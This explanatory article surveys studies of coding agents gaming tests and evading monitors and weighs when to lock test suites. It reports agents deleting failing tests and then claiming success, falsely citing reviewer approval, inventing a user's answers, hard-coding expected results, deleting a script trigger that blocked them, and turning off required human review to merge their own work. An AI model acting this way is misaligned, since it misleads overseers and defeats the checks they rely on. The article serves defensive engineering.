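The largest study of real use comes from Transluce, an organisation that researches AI behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined about 8,600 coding sessions for overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling is when an agent's report makes the work look more complete or better checked than it is, and monitor evasion is when an agent weakens or skips a check on its work without permission. An AI judge read each transcript, and a second model challenged every verdict of severe misbehaviour. A case counted as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching customers.

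The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and severe overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The study's headline figure of around 2% therefore applies only to the public sessions. Across both sets, the rate for each behaviour is closer to 1%. One user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because those sessions contained explicit review rules that the agents could break.

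A lock is meant to prevent some of these cases. One agent had to convert a set of integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. It deleted a failing test it hadn't managed to convert, then reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick. Other agents falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* also describes an agent whose tool for questioning the user was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up an answer to each question and saved them as the user's decisions. An approval workflow that relied on the agent's report would have accepted these invented answers.

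Monitor evasion includes much more than test gaming, such as merging code without a required review, so severe test gaming was presumably rarer than 1.9% even in the public sessions. But the severe rates leave out milder cases and any that the transcript alone couldn't prove.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that looked for test tampering. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) worked through three-step tasks in up to twenty small projects. They edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which was expected because the tasks asked for new tests. A lock on the whole test folder would have obstructed nearly all of this work, so a practical lock has to let agents add tests in new files.

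Dhuri then screened the steps for removed assertions, new skip markers, and projects that passed with the agent's tests but failed with the original ones. The screen flagged 45 steps, or 9%, in which agents had removed 101 assertion lines in total. It found no new skip markers and no project that passed only with the agent's tests, so the removed lines weren't hiding a failure that the original tests would have caught. Some of the removals may have been ordinary repairs, since a file comparison can show a rewritten assertion as one line removed and another added.

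Tests modified in accepted pull requests also rarely lose all their own assertions. Milanese and colleagues found that this happened to 0.79% of the modified test functions in pull requests involving agents, compared with 0.49% in other pull requests. These losses were concentrated in a few projects, and some may have come from programmers moving the checks into shared helper functions, so the figures don't show that agents weaken tests more often than people do.

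Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, ran Claude Code 200 times on a small program that adds sales tax. Two tests required a rate of 15%, but a third required a result of 116 for an input of 100. No single rate or rounding rule could satisfy all three, so an agent that left the tests unchanged could pass only by writing a special case for 100. In some runs, the project already contained a similar hack for another input, marked in a comment as approved by a reviewer.

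None of the 200 runs added a special case for the contradictory test. But in all 80 runs that started with the old hack in place, the agent left it there. The count of zero also covers only hard-coded answers, so it would not include any run where the agent made the suite pass by editing the contradictory test.

### Why impossible tasks produce higher rates

These rates are far below those in ImpossibleBench, where GPT-5 gamed more than half of the tasks in some sets. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. An agent has little reason to game a test it can pass honestly, and every ImpossibleBench task contained a test it couldn't. Suppose 2 of every 100 tasks in an ordinary project contain such an impossible test, and an agent games half of them. Its overall rate is then 1%, even though it games impossible tests about as often as GPT-5 did in those sets.

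The studies also count different things. ImpossibleBench counts every pass as gaming, while Zhang's severe rates count only the worst cases. In real sessions, nobody knows in advance which tests are wrong, so some gaming goes unnoticed.

The choice of model must matter too. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) gave agents a test that contradicted their task and recorded how many had written the expected answer into their code by the first test run. The share was 86.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 67.8% for Kimi, 20% for DeepSeek and Qwen, 3.3% for Gemini and zero for Claude. Mawer's task was also impossible to pass honestly, but Mawer used only Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so a team can't infer much from the result about agents that run other models.

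Instructions also affect whether agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code that satisfied it. When working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule. That rose to 44% (30 of 68) when Vaid added a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and to 94% among agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

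Developers who lock their tests often tell the agent that the task is finished when the tests pass, which is close to the sentence Vaid added. A lock doesn't prevent agents from cheating by tailoring their code to the test, as Vaid's did. It is safer to tell the agent that the code must meet the requirement and to ask it to report any test that contradicts that requirement. Teams should also delete old special cases, because Vaid's results suggest that some models will copy them.

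### A break-even calculation

A rough calculation can show when locking a test suite is worth the reviewer's time. It compares requiring a person to approve every edit to an existing test with letting the agent edit tests freely and having a reviewer read the finished work as usual.

| Assumption, per 1,000 tasks | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that modify existing tests | 165 | Qi and colleagues: 37.5% of agents' performance fixes changed tests, and 44% of those modified existing ones |
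| Extra time per approval | 5 minutes | Illustrative |
| Tasks that involve test gaming | 10 | Illustrative, but close to the combined rate of severe evasion in Zhang's sessions |
| Gaming that ordinary review catches | 50% | Illustrative |
| Remaining gaming that the lock stops | 80% | Illustrative, but plausible for agents that mostly game tests by editing them |

The approvals take 165 × 5 = 825 minutes, or nearly 14 hours. Ordinary review catches five of the ten gaming cases, and the lock stops four of the other five. The team therefore spends 825 ÷ 4, or about 206 minutes, for each incident the lock prevents. The lock is worthwhile if preventing an average incident is worth more than that much of the team's time, counting the time to find and fix the bug and any harm to customers.

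In general:

Break-even cost = (test edits × minutes per approval) ÷ (gaming cases × share that review misses × share that the lock stops)

The result is very sensitive to the gaming rate and the approval time. The next table changes those two and keeps the other assumptions.

| Gaming cases per 1,000 tasks | 1 minute per approval | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 hours | 34 hours | 103 hours |
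| 5 | 1.4 hours | 6.9 hours | 21 hours |
| 10 | 41 minutes | 3.4 hours | 10 hours |
| 20 | 21 minutes | 1.7 hours | 5.2 hours |

According to the report that Cawley covers, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less, which is a reason to look at the upper rows. With one gaming case per 1,000 tasks and five-minute approvals, the lock is worthwhile only if an incident does more harm than losing 34 hours of work. A bug in a prototype rarely does that much harm, but a wrong shipping charge on thousands of orders might.

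The other assumptions are uncertain too. Performance fixes are not typical of everyday work, and many of the test edits in that study were regenerated snapshots from a single project. The break-even point rises from 206 to 275 minutes using the 22% that Milanese and colleagues found for pull requests involving agents. It rises to 825 minutes if the agent mostly writes special cases into the program and the lock stops only 20% of the remaining gaming.

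Other changes favour the lock. If reviewers already spend three minutes on each test edit, the approval adds only two, and the break-even point falls to about 83 minutes. The calculation also omits the benefit of the approver catching honest mistakes, such as an agent rewriting an assertion when only the set-up code was out of date. But it also omits some of the lock's drawbacks, including waiting time, the work of building the scripts, and good edits that someone wrongly refuses.

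### How much of the suite to lock

Some developers would lock every existing test. This rule is easy to state and enforce, because nobody has to decide in advance which tests matter, and a script can treat any unapproved change as a violation. It suits a team with sound tests when mistakes would have serious consequences.

A full lock also blocks much legitimate work. Reviewers may then tire of the requests and approve them without reading, and agents may look for ways round the lock. Phoenix, who locks finished production code, warns that if half the project is locked, the agent "starts lying about what it did". Phoenix recommends locking only the few functions a developer really trusts, because a hidden workaround is worse than an open edit. This is one developer's experience, but it is consistent with the behaviour of agents that distort a program to pass an incorrect test.

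A partial lock covers a small set of acceptance tests, which check from the user's point of view that the program does what the business asked for. The agent may still edit the unit tests, which check small pieces of code. In the Tessl podcast interview *Lada Kesseler* (2026), Kesseler, a programmer, describes keeping high-level behavioural tests in a form the agent can't easily edit and letting it work freely on everything beneath them. Kesseler trusts AI-written tests less than AI-written code, because agents sometimes cheat by commenting out a failing test.

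In the shop, a locked acceptance test could place a 60-euro order and check the total the customer pays. The agent could still rename `fee`, split it in two or rewrite its unit tests without asking. Most requests to change the locked tests would then be about product decisions, where a person's judgement is most useful.

This arrangement can also take less approval time for each incident it prevents. Suppose the acceptance tests account for 33 of the 165 edits, and locking them alone prevents two of the four incidents. Approving those edits takes 165 minutes, or about 83 minutes per incident. Locking the rest of the suite adds 660 minutes of approvals and prevents the other two incidents, at 330 minutes each. These shares are invented, but a team can use the same comparison to decide whether to lock more tests.

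But a small set of acceptance tests will miss some bugs. If free shipping starts at 75 euros and the shop's locked tests cover orders of 40, 60 and 80 euros, they can't detect a function that charges shipping on an order of exactly 75. An agent could introduce this bug and change the unit test that would have caught it. The team should lock boundary cases for important rules, even if they look like details, and have a script flag any unit test that loses an assertion.

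The remaining option is to leave all the tests open to the agent's edits and judge the result. The team runs hidden tests on the finished program, checks important outputs and watches for errors after release. This avoids interruptions during the work and can catch failures unrelated to test edits.

In an example from Dhuri's experiment, the agents had a rules file that required a unique key with any request a program might send twice, such as a payment, so that the server wouldn't act on it twice. The file also required the agents to implement exactly what each task specified. Codex CLI added the key to requests even when the task hadn't mentioned one. Its own tests passed in all 36 steps with this file, but in 11 of them it reported the task complete while fewer than half of Dhuri's hidden tests passed. Dhuri considers Codex's reading of the rules defensible. Locking the existing tests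 would not have revealed the disagreement, because the fault was in the new code and the new tests.

But outcome checks work only where someone has written them. Hidden tests, like visible ones, become obsolete when requirements change, and errors outside their coverage may reach customers. By then, the agent may have edited the old test that would have identified the cause. Letting the agent edit tests is reasonable for a prototype, or for a service whose errors appear quickly and are easy to reverse. It is much riskier for prices, payments or stored data, where a fault can do damage for days before anyone notices.

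### Matching the workflow to the change

A team doesn't have to use one workflow for everything. The kind of change largely determines which of them is worth the effort.

| Situation | Human-approved edits | Separate sessions | Snapshot re-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | Rarely needed; a request to change an expected value suggests a bug | Start with implementation and keep every existing test locked | Output should stay the same, so treat any difference as a bug until someone explains it |
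| Interface change | Usually the best choice: approve one renaming rule and let a script check the edits | Useful if the team can settle the new names and inputs in advance | Useful only if the stored output includes the interface |
| Changed requirement | Enough when only one or two tests are affected | Usually the best choice for rules that a few assertions can describe | Usually the best choice for receipts, web pages and tables of examples |
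| Unattended run | The agent saves its requests and continues with other work | Usually the best choice, if a person approves the tests before the run | The agent saves new output beside the old, and a person decides later |

Unattended runs need the most preparation, because nobody is there to notice a bad decision. Separating specification from implementation isn't enough if agents control both. *Sol loves to cheat* (jumploops, 2026) describes an automated routine in which a supervising agent asked other agents for a design, then a detailed specification, then the program. The system scored 94% on Terminal Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, before the developer discovered that GPT-5.6 Sol was starting to cheat. The written specifications didn't prevent the cheating, though the account doesn't show that automation caused it.

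The agent must also be unable to remove the lock. In one of Zhang's cases, a script blocked a supervising agent from editing code directly, and the agent deleted the trigger that started the script. In another, an agent switched off the project's requirement for human review, merged its own work, and then switched the requirement back on. Before leaving an agent to work overnight, a developer should check that the agent's account can't change the lock, the scripts that enforce it, or the project's merge rules.
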